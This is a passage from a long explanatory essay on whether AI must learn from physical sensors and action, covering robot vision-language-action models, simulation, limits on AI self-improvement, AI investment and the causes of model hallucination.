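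Even then, a network that received up to 100 past positions mainly learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues obtained a precise representation of force only when they limited the network to the last two positions. The reason is that, over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*².

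The first two terms on the right continue the planet's current motion. To get the third, the network has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Given 100 positions, the network can extend the ellipse without calculating any force.

The reply shows that this type of network can learn something close to Newton's law from measurements. It also strengthens the case that sensor data doesn't ensure a correct model, because networks trained on nearly the same data produced nonsense, ellipses or forces depending on how the researchers set them up. An ellipse is enough to predict the path of an undisturbed planet, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if something pushed the planet off course.

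Choosing the network with the best predictions wouldn't have solved the problem either. The network that fitted ellipses predicted distant positions more accurately than the network that calculated forces, because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that advantage.

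## Learning from action with robots and simulated bodies

A system needs examples of pushes and their results to learn what a push does, and a system with a body can produce these examples itself.

### What acting adds to watching

Suppose a camera records the barometer in Anna's kitchen and the weather outside for 100 days, 20 of them stormy. The needle points to "low" on 18 of the stormy days and 8 of the others, so 18 of the 26 low readings (69%) come with a storm. The needle also drops before the storm arrives, so the recording alone can't rule out that the needle causes the storms.

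Anna then opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" every morning for another 100 days. Storms still come on about 20 of them. Researchers who study causation write the difference as

P(storm | needle low) = 0.69, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.20,

where "do" means that someone set the needle instead of reading it. The needle therefore doesn't cause storms. To find out what moves the needle, Anna could put the barometer in a sealed jar and pump out some of the air. The needle drops although no storm follows. This suggests that it responds to air pressure, and that falling pressure explains why low readings and storms go together.

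A learner can sometimes learn from an experiment that someone else ran. A video of Anna pushing the needle contains the same evidence, and a text-trained model can answer the barometer question because people have written about it. Acting matters most when nobody has recorded the result, such as how hard you can push a particular glass before it tips over.

The push also has to be independent of whatever else affects the outcome. If Anna pushed the needle only on days with dark clouds, low readings would coincide with storms again. Robots face this problem when they learn from recordings of human operators. If operators squeeze wet glasses harder than dry ones, and wet glasses slip more often, squeezing hard will be correlated with dropping the glass in the recordings.

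In the classic experiment on learning by acting, in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness, except for about three hours a day in a lit, striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum in a harness. A bar linked the harness to a small gondola that carried the other kitten around in the same way, so both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The walking kittens learned to put out a paw when someone lowered them towards a surface and to avoid what looked like a steep drop, but the carried kittens did neither reliably.

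Visual input alone was therefore not enough for these skills. But the tests measured movements, so the passengers may have seen the drop without being able to use it to guide their legs. They also caught up after two days of moving freely in a lit room. The experiment is good evidence that visually guided movement takes practice, but weaker evidence that an animal must act to understand what it sees.

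Ma and Narayanan accept that learning about causes requires interaction but deny that it requires a body. In their view, an agent learns causes by finding out which of its actions change its surroundings, and those surroundings only need consistent rules. A program that changes one line of code and runs it again is doing the same thing as Anna with the needle. Ma and Narayanan also point to programs that became superhuman at chess and Go through trial and error. They go too far when they claim that a program without interaction could not generalise beyond its training. Their evidence is that language models perform better with tools, which doesn't show that models can't generalise without them. But their main point holds, and it narrows the argument for robots, because learning causes by experiment requires a body only when the causes are physical.

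### How a vision-language-action model works

Most robot models start by learning from people's actions, not their own. A well-documented example is π0.5, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025 to control wheeled robots with two arms. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the process is roughly this:

1. Developers start with a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the web.
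2. People operate robots remotely to do tasks such as putting away dishes. The robots record camera images, joint positions and the operators' commands.
3. Training adjusts the network so that, given the images, the joint positions and an instruction, it outputs the commands that the operator gave.
4. When the robot works alone, the model receives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate". It then outputs commands for the next second of movement, based on the smaller task and no longer on the original instruction.

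One second of robot movement consists of 50 lists of 18 or 19 numbers, which specify the positions of the arms, grippers and torso and the speed of the wheels. One way for a model to output these numbers is to predict them as compressed tokens, one at a time, like words. This makes training fast, but generating the tokens is too slow to control a robot in real time.

The alternative is flow matching, which is closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. Suppose the operator set a joint to 0.8. Training draws a random number as noise, say −0.4, and mixes it with the command. A mixture of 25% command and 75% noise, for example, gives −0.1. From this mixture, the network learns to predict the command minus the noise, which is 1.2. To produce a new movement, the network starts from random numbers and moves them in the predicted direction in ten small steps.

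Flow matching also avoids the averaging that blurs predicted video. If half the operators moved the arm to the left of a glass and half moved it to the right, the average path would go through the glass. Flow matching produces one path or the other. Black and colleagues used tokens for the first phase of training and added flow matching in the second.

### What π0.5 learned from

The most relevant training data for π0.5 was about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources. These included recordings of robot arms fixed in place in other homes, recordings of many types of robot in laboratories, human-written labels for the steps of a task, and captions and questions about images from the web.

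Black and colleagues tested the robot in three homes that weren't in the training data. It consistently put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer, and most tasks took two to five minutes. The robot received partial credit for partial success, so putting half of the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

They also varied the number of places in the wheeled-robot data from 3 to 104 and tested the results in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more places. With all 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. Models trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

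Physical Intelligence's shorter account, *π0.5* (2025), gives figures for versions of the model trained without one kind of data. In the test, the robot had to put objects that people named into a drawer or a sink.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: success | Unfamiliar kinds: chose the right object | Unfamiliar kinds: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 80% | 74% |
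| Without laboratory recordings | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones, so the two sets probably differed in difficulty, and comparing rows is safer than comparing columns. Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but helped a lot with unfamiliar ones, as you would expect if it taught the model the names and appearance of more things.

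More surprisingly, the robot trained without recordings from fixed robots in other homes (last row) chose the right object only a third of the time, but its rate of correct placement was nearly as high. Most of the loss therefore came from matching the instruction to the right object rather than from moving it. Robot data seems to have improved perceptual grounding as well as motor skill. The second row understates how much the model gained from text and images, because even the version without web data started from a vision-language model that had already learned from the web.

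### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that could do some tasks without having trained on recordings of them. It has about 5 billion parameters and builds on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3. Unlike most earlier models, it also learns from failures. People give each recording a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and software adds how long the task took. When the robot is running, the developers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry, but it kept improving when the labels were included.

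A separate image-generating model can also give the model a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. This helped most when an instruction contradicted the training data. For example, the recordings showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back, and the robot needed the generated pictures to return food to the fridge successfully.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. It also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. Operators of the smaller robots in the training data often tilted the gripper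 to pick up cloth. The model used a vertical grip that suited the larger arms better, so it wasn't just replaying recorded movements.

Longer tasks needed more help. A person had to give the robot instructions one step at a time to get it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Ai and colleagues then trained a version that produced such instructions itself, and it did about as well without the person. They admit that it is hard to establish which tasks are new, because the training data is large and varied. It included similar kitchen appliances in videos of people and in other researchers' recordings.

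Google DeepMind announced its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's results from more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's in relative terms. The robot closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0%, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0%. On a Mercedes production line it succeeded 96% of the time. These are large improvements, but the report doesn't say which tasks were absent from the training data, so the success rates can't be compared with the 60% to 80% for π0.7.

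### A chatbot that controls robots

Researchers have connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to robots and had it choose the movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model received no demonstrations and no training for these robots or tasks. People gave it written information, such as where the cameras were and how far each joint could turn, and in some cases where to grip an object. Most trials had a limit of 60 minutes.

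| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on one robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

These results count against the strongest form of the argument for sensor data, because a model that learned mostly from text and images, and perhaps some sound and video, can move solid objects with a body it has never controlled. The pattern of failures supports a weaker form, because plugging something in depends on small differences in position and force that a camera often can't show and people rarely write down.

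The model's mistakes in simulation support the same conclusion, because a person would have noticed them by touch. When it had to hang a mug on a peg, it saw the handle overlap the peg in the camera image and treated the mug as hung, although the peg hadn't gone through the handle. In later attempts, it concluded from the robot's fingers closing that they were touching the mug, but they weren't.

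In one case, the model controlled a two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the mouth of the vase. The model moved the other arm until its camera could, then inserted the flower. Human operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few examples of moving a camera to get a better view. A robot that only imitates operators therefore has little opportunity to learn to move its cameras to see what it needs.

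The main practical obstacle is speed. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot, describes a simulated humanoid that moved for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours. The simulator paused the physics while waiting for each answer, but a real humanoid can't stop in the middle of a step.

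Both teams therefore also combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, which is much faster. The joint research team behind the tests on eight robots tried the combination on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks. π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time, even with extra training on those tasks, and GPT-6 Astra alone 15.6%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed four of π0.5's proposed movements at a time and could change or reject them, the success rate was 25.8%. It reached 54.2% when GPT-6 Astra could also consult notes and programs it had prepared from demonstrations. When GPT-6 Astra only set goals and left the movements to π0.5, the success rate was just 5.8%, so the improvement depended on checking the movements.

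### Trial and error

Training a robot only to imitate its operators does little to make it better than they are, but reinforcement learning can reward it for outperforming them. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a version of its model that learns from its own experience to succeed more often and work faster. In March 2026, the company described a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data from real robots.

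The best evidence that this experience helps comes from π0.7, a general model whose training data included recordings of π*0.6 as it practised making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7 matched the versions of π*0.6 that had specialised in each task, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. When Ai and colleagues removed all the recordings of robots working on their own from the training data, performance fell substantially. But removing those recordings also removed failures and left the model with less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

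Practice is harder in the real world because mistakes have consequences. When GPT-6 Astra had ten times the official RoboDojo step limit, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could notice failed movements and try again. Retrying in simulation doesn't damage anything real, but on real robots, safety limits, wear and the need to react in time make it much harder. Some mistakes were permanent even in simulation. In one case, the robot knocked over a cup and put it upright again but couldn't recover the spilled liquid.

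### Training in simulation

Zhang and colleagues describe training robots in simulation as standard practice, but transferring what they learn to messy, changing surroundings as unsolved. A simulator needs a value for the friction between a gripper and a glass, and a robot that has practised with the wrong value may drop a real glass. Developers often vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range. This works less well when the simulator omits an effect entirely, such as how a wet cloth sticks to itself.

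The size of the gap between simulation and real robots depends on the task. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, moving rigid objects was about as reliable on real robots as in simulation, but handling cloth, making precise contact and completing long tasks remained much harder.

Developers can also generate practice data instead of calculating it from physical laws. Nvidia trained its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 on 50 generated examples for each of eight new behaviours. The model then succeeded in 90% of attempts at pressing a button, 55% at pouring water and 15% at moving a computer mouse, and averaged about 47% across all eight. Nobody had recorded an operator doing these tasks, but Nvidia points out that the model still trained on them explicitly, so the results don't show that it can do tasks it hasn't trained on.

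The startup Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model trained without simulated data. When the developers gave it a simulated recording of a task as an example, the real robot could do the task, even when the objects differed in size and position. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned from real objects how to handle them. Errors in the simulator's physics therefore matter less, though Generalist demonstrated this transfer from simulation for only some tasks.

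### From human hands to robots

People do far more manual work than robots, so recordings of people are an obvious source of data. But video alone, like the video used to pretrain V-JEPA 2, lacks the commands that a robot needs, and a person's hand differs from a gripper. One solution is to have people work with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera and resembles the robot's own. The recorded movements transfer to the robot much more directly than those of a bare hand would.

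This has allowed developers to collect much more data. The wheeled robots recorded about 400 hours for π0.5. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a 2026 model that trained on more than 100,000 hours of movements recorded with hand-held devices and can follow instructions in places new to it. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data. That is about 31 times the waking hours of the four-year-old in LeCun's calculation.

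More hours of data seem to help. Generalist reports that larger training runs improved its models predictably, and that GEN-1.5's error in predicting the next movement was still falling after eight months of training. It also reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at simple tasks where earlier models managed 64%, with one hour of robot data for each result. But a lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean more success at new tasks, and the number of hours doesn't measure how varied the data is. When Ai and colleagues removed a fifth of π0.7's robot data, its success at new tasks fell much more if they removed the recordings with the most varied tasks than if they removed a random fifth.

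### Do robots still need language models?

The systems with the best-documented results, except Generalist's, rely heavily on text and images. π0.5 and π0.7 started from vision-language models, the Gemini Robotics line builds on Google's general models, and GPT-6 Astra is a general model. So far, developers have mostly added robot data to language models instead of replacing the models. This fits the π0.5 experiment, where web data helped the robot identify unfamiliar objects and robot data helped it both identify and move them.

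Generalist's models are the main counterexample. The company trained them "from the ground up on physical experience", and GEN-1.5 can learn a new task from a single recording of 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten tasks such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time after one example. Further training on five minutes of recordings, with ten updates to the network, raised this to 83%. One version that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush also used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, which none of its sweeping examples showed.

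Like LeCun, Generalist argues that some movements are hard to describe, such as pressing two Lego bricks together. GEN-1.5 is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn such movements from a demonstration instead. But the tasks were short and simple, and the model can also take language as an input.

Its 59% also can't be compared with π0.7's 60% to 80%, because the tasks, the robots and the amount of help differed. A fair test would train two copies of the same network on the same robot recordings, start only one from a language model, and give both the same unfamiliar tasks.

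## Would grounding speed up or slow down AI progress?

Robots have gained a lot from language models, but it is less clear how much AI in general would gain from robots, cameras and other contact with the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that learning from experience would take AI far beyond human abilities, but that physical experience might slow its progress. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning.

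### Is human text running out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. It projects that, if trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

LeCun's figures give a similar date. His estimate of a typical training corpus tripled between 2024 and 2026, to 30 trillion tokens. If the corpus keeps tripling every two years, it will reach 300 trillion in another 2 × log(10)/log(3) ≈ 4.2 years, or about 2030. He chose these numbers to illustrate talks, so the date is only a rough check.

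The shortage may already be having an effect. Every five years, Stanford's AI100 project asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI. This year's panel found that developers who keep adding computing power and data are running short of new, high-quality data, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Some languages have far less text to begin with. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government now plans to build national datasets for AI.

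Developers who run out of text have alternatives to sensor data. The AI100 panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Villalobos and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data, learning more from the same amount of text, and transferring knowledge from fields where data is plentiful. Video could be one of those fields, but developers may not need it if the other methods work well enough.

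### Why experience might go further than text

Silver and Sutton's main argument would apply even if the supply of text were unlimited. They accept that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but it can't copy a theorem or drug that nobody has discovered yet. Human ratings don't solve this, because a rater who fails to recognise a good new idea will give it a low score.

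Silver and Sutton use the history of science to argue that AI must test its ideas against the world, as people have. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one view to the next by forming hypotheses and testing them.

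Experience also helps because it changes as the learner improves. Suppose a robot practises in Anna's kitchen. At first it drops most of the glasses, so it mainly learns about grasping. Once it can hold a glass of water, it starts to spill, and it learns about pouring. A fixed set of recordings would offer the same lessons however good the robot became. For the same reason, Silver and Sutton expect a strong system to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data.

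Their main example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, has no physical sensors. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The claim that text limits a system to roughly what people know is less convincing. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. A model could combine a measurement from one paper with a theory from another and reach a conclusion that neither author saw. AlphaProof also needed human proofs to get started, so it shows that experience can add to human data but doesn't show that experience can replace it.

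### The mathematics of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. AI produced many other results around the same time. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

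The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required no camera, robot or physical measurement. This refutes the broad claim that AI can't get much further in any field without learning from the physical world. Images don't show how the prime numbers are distributed, but Anthropic's models train on them, so we can't rule out that they helped indirectly.

A proof about prime numbers doesn't refute LeCun's narrower claim, because he exempts mathematics and programming. His argument is about machines that have to deal with physical objects.

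The results fit Silver and Sutton's argument about feedback better. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a model can try an idea, find the error and try again without waiting for a mathematician to check its work.

But we can't tell from the results how much this feedback contributed. A proof checker can supply rewards during training or confirm a finished proof, and only the second use is documented for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude took the lead near the end. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and only about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

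Feedback is also unusually easy to get in mathematics, because the rules are explicit and a computer can apply them exactly, as often as needed. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how fast a system would learn when each attempt involves a physical object, such as a glass.

### Freelance projects and housework

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Little more than a year later, Anthropic reported a score about 16 times as high, 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Models that learn mostly from text and images are therefore improving very fast at work that people do on a computer.

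Progress in housework has been much slower. In July 2026, LeCun said that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, and that no machine could match even a house cat, The Next Web reports. Zhang and colleagues write that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably in limited settings, but that most robot demonstrations are still short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories.

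In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), the roboticist Martial Hebert says that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug. Picking one up involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word. His example needs qualifying because GPT-6 Astra can move rigid objects with real robots, but its failures at inserting a plug support his point about contact.

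Missing sensor data is probably not the only reason for the gap. Housework also demands very high reliability. If a chore takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the chore 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A robot also can't undo a mistake like breaking a glass, whereas a flawed report can be redrafted. Robots must also be cheap, safe and fast enough to be worth buying, and better training data would only partly help with that.

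### Does physical learning help with abstract tasks?

More sensor data would probably improve robots. It would speed up AI as a whole only if what a system learned from handling objects also helped it with tasks such as programming or planning a budget. This is plausible, because these tasks also involve causes, quantities and the order of events. For example, a robot that has learned to clear a table before wiping it has learned something about planning.

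Direct evidence for such transfer is thin. A good test would add robot data to a language model's training and measure whether the model got better at abstract tasks than an otherwise identical one. Black and colleagues found that recordings from other robots helped π0.5 match instructions to the right objects, but that is a physical task. Driess and colleagues (2023) came closer to this test in *PaLM-E*. They trained language models on images and robot data, then measured their language skills. The smallest model lost 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost about 4%. Large models can therefore learn about robots without forgetting much, but this isn't evidence that robot data improved their language.

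*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. After reinforcement learning on simple arcade-style games such as Snake, a 7-billion-parameter model did better on math problems with pictures, although this training had included no equations or worked solutions. But Snake runs on a computer, has exact rules and keeps score, so the experiment supports learning by trial and error more than it supports learning from sensors.

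Other findings suggest that abstract reasoning doesn't depend on large amounts of sensory data. People born blind reason as well as sighted people, and Han and colleagues found that training on code and mathematics prepared a model for visual puzzles, the reverse of sensory data improving abstract reasoning. Physical learning could still help, but a forecast of faster progress in every field needs stronger evidence.

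### The natural brake

Silver and Sutton also suggest that the need for physical experience might slow progress by acting as a "natural brake" on AI's ability to improve itself. An improvement that depends on such experience can't arrive faster than someone can carry out the actions and observe the results. Even if AI designs a new drug in an afternoon, people still have to test it in trials.

The slowdown from physical trials depends on the kind of trial. Suppose a robot needs 100 million attempts, the number of proofs AlphaProof generated, and each attempt takes one minute. One robot working without a break would need about 190 years. The table compares this with a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year.

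| Number of robots | 100 million one-minute attempts | One-year drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 69 days | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 100 minutes | 1 year |

The middle column assumes that the attempts don't depend on each other. In practice, a robot learns from one round of attempts before starting the next. If it needs 1,000 rounds of 100,000 one-minute attempts, a million robots will take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, instead of 100 minutes, and 900,000 of them will be idle. More machines help only until every attempt in a round has its own robot. After that, the total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of one attempt. For the same reason, a drug that needs three successive one-year trials takes three years.

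Even medical trials can sometimes be shortened by recruiting more patients. If researchers have to wait for 100 heart attacks among patients with a 1% yearly risk, the trial will take about a year with 10,000 patients and about a month with 120,000. But recruiting more patients doesn't help if the question is whether a side effect appears after a year.

A more serious weakness is that the need for physical trials slows only progress that requires physical experience. Developers can have AI write code, train a new model and test it on mathematics without any such trials. The proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can improve a great deal this way. If so, physical trials would delay new drugs and household robots but not the software that designs them. Trials would slow AI's self-improvement only if the strong version of the case for grounding were true, meaning that further progress in general depended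 on contact with the physical world.

### Ways around the brake

Simulation is the most obvious way to save time. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than reality would also reduce the 190 years to 69 days, without any real robots. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning in simulators, which produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, didn't carry over from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life.

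Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Robots routinely train in simulation, but drug trials are harder to replace with it. A simulator could replace a trial only if it already included the drug's effects on the body, which the trial is supposed to find out. Simulation can still help researchers choose which drugs to test, so they waste fewer years on bad candidates.

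Developers can also run many machines in parallel, or record many people. The half a million hours of data behind Generalist's GEN-1 model equals 30 million one-minute attempts, almost a third of the total in the table. Recordings are less useful if they all show the same thing, as Ai and colleagues found when they removed the most varied ones from π0.7's training data. But a robot that starts from a pretrained model may need far fewer attempts. The training data for π0.5 included 400 hours of housework by wheeled robots, which is only 24,000 minutes.

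The most ambitious way to avoid this slowdown is for robots to build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three possible stages. AI would first direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and their factories could double in number about once a year using current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

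A fleet that starts with *N* robots and doubles every year completes, after *T* years,

*N* × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

robot-years of work. With one robot at the start, the fleet would complete the 190 robot-years in about 7 years. With 1,000 robots, it would need 65 days, compared with 69 without any growth. Doubling therefore matters most when robots are scarce or the task is enormous, and it makes no difference to a drug trial that must last a year.

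Forethought's scenario also depends on robots that can do nearly all the work in mines, in factories and on building sites. Today's robots can't, and they would need much of the physical experience that the explosion is meant to provide in order to learn. The stage in which AI directs people avoids this problem because people already have the skills. If they wore cameras and sensors while they worked, they could also produce training data for later robots.

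### The money and the missing data

Investors are putting large sums into these ideas. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old and was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. LeCun expects world models to be used first in industry, such as for controlling factories and engines.

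Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). The company plans to build "superlearners" on Google's cloud computers (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). It is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience but doesn't have to use cameras or robots. Its funding therefore supports learning from experience, but may not support learning from physical sensors.

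Companies that build world models have attracted money too. Odyssey raised $310 million in June (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). By September, former members of Google DeepMind's Genie team were in talks to raise up to $700 million for their startup Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). That month, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chip maker AMD, where Fei-Fei Li will become chief scientist. World Labs said it needed greater scale and closer access to hardware, and it expects the deal to close by the end of 2026.

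AMI Labs, Ineffable and Odyssey raised about $2.4 billion between them. ABC News reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers of language models, so investment in alternatives is still comparatively small. Neither figure is good evidence about which approach will work. Investors can profit from a company that sells factory software or video games even if its technology never leads to more general intelligence.

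These companies also can't immediately buy the data they need most. Ordinary video is abundant, but Zhang and colleagues consider recordings that pair what a machine senses with the commands it receives to be the scarcest input. Nobody can download these from the web in large amounts, so developers have to collect them by operating machines in the real world. This favours companies that already have many robots or vehicles in use. Each new machine produces more data, which can improve the next model and help sell more machines.

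Zhang and colleagues want governments to fund shared collections of robot data so that universities and startups can compete. Li, who co-wrote their brief, runs a company that could benefit from such data, but robot data really is scarce. China is already putting state money and shared data infrastructure into robotics. Zhang and colleagues are unsure whether physical data can make up for less computing power.

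Robots need data from many places to become useful, but few people will buy them until they are. This cycle could make progress in robotics slow at first and much faster later. Developers can use hand-held grippers to collect some of the data before they have any robots to sell.

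## Would learning from observation make models more truthful?

If Anna says that her glass was cracked before it fell, her statement is testimony. We can learn about the glass from it only if she knows the truth and reports it. A photograph of the crack is an observation. It can mislead too, but not through faulty memory or a wish to avoid blame. Advocates of sensor data hope that models that learn from observations will pick up fewer of people's mistakes and lies.

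Text-trained models learn mostly from testimony. Next-word prediction rewards them for matching what people wrote, so predicting a popular mistake counts as correct every time that mistake appears in the training data.

### Copied mistakes and new ones

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called mistakes that models learn this way imitative falsehoods. In 2021, they published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot could give you arthritis. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The scores are long out of date, but they showed that getting better at predicting text can make a model less truthful.

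Observation can correct such mistakes only if someone observes the right thing. A camera in Anna's kitchen wouldn't settle the question about knuckles, because that requires X-rays of many people's hands and a record of their habits.

Models also state falsehoods that nobody wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly earns 0.1 points on average if it guesses, and nothing if it answers "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want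 to change how the most popular tests score answers, instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved that models which predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

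Neither explanation depends on the data being testimony. A robot that has looked inside all but one of Anna's cupboards will still guess what is in the last one if its training rewarded guesses.

### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to keep the text but change how models learn from it. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system called the Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

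1. Software converts all the training data into statements of two kinds. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. A factual statement records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem.
2. For each communication act, the system also has to consider whether the claim is true. This is a latent variable, which means that the data doesn't contain its value and the system has to infer it. A component called the Explainer proposes other latent variables, such as the speaker's motives.
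3. Training adjusts a network, the Predictor, so that its probabilities approach those that Bayes' rule would give for the whole dataset, starting from a preference for simpler explanations.
4. Users can then ask how likely a claim is to be true, instead of what a person would say about it.

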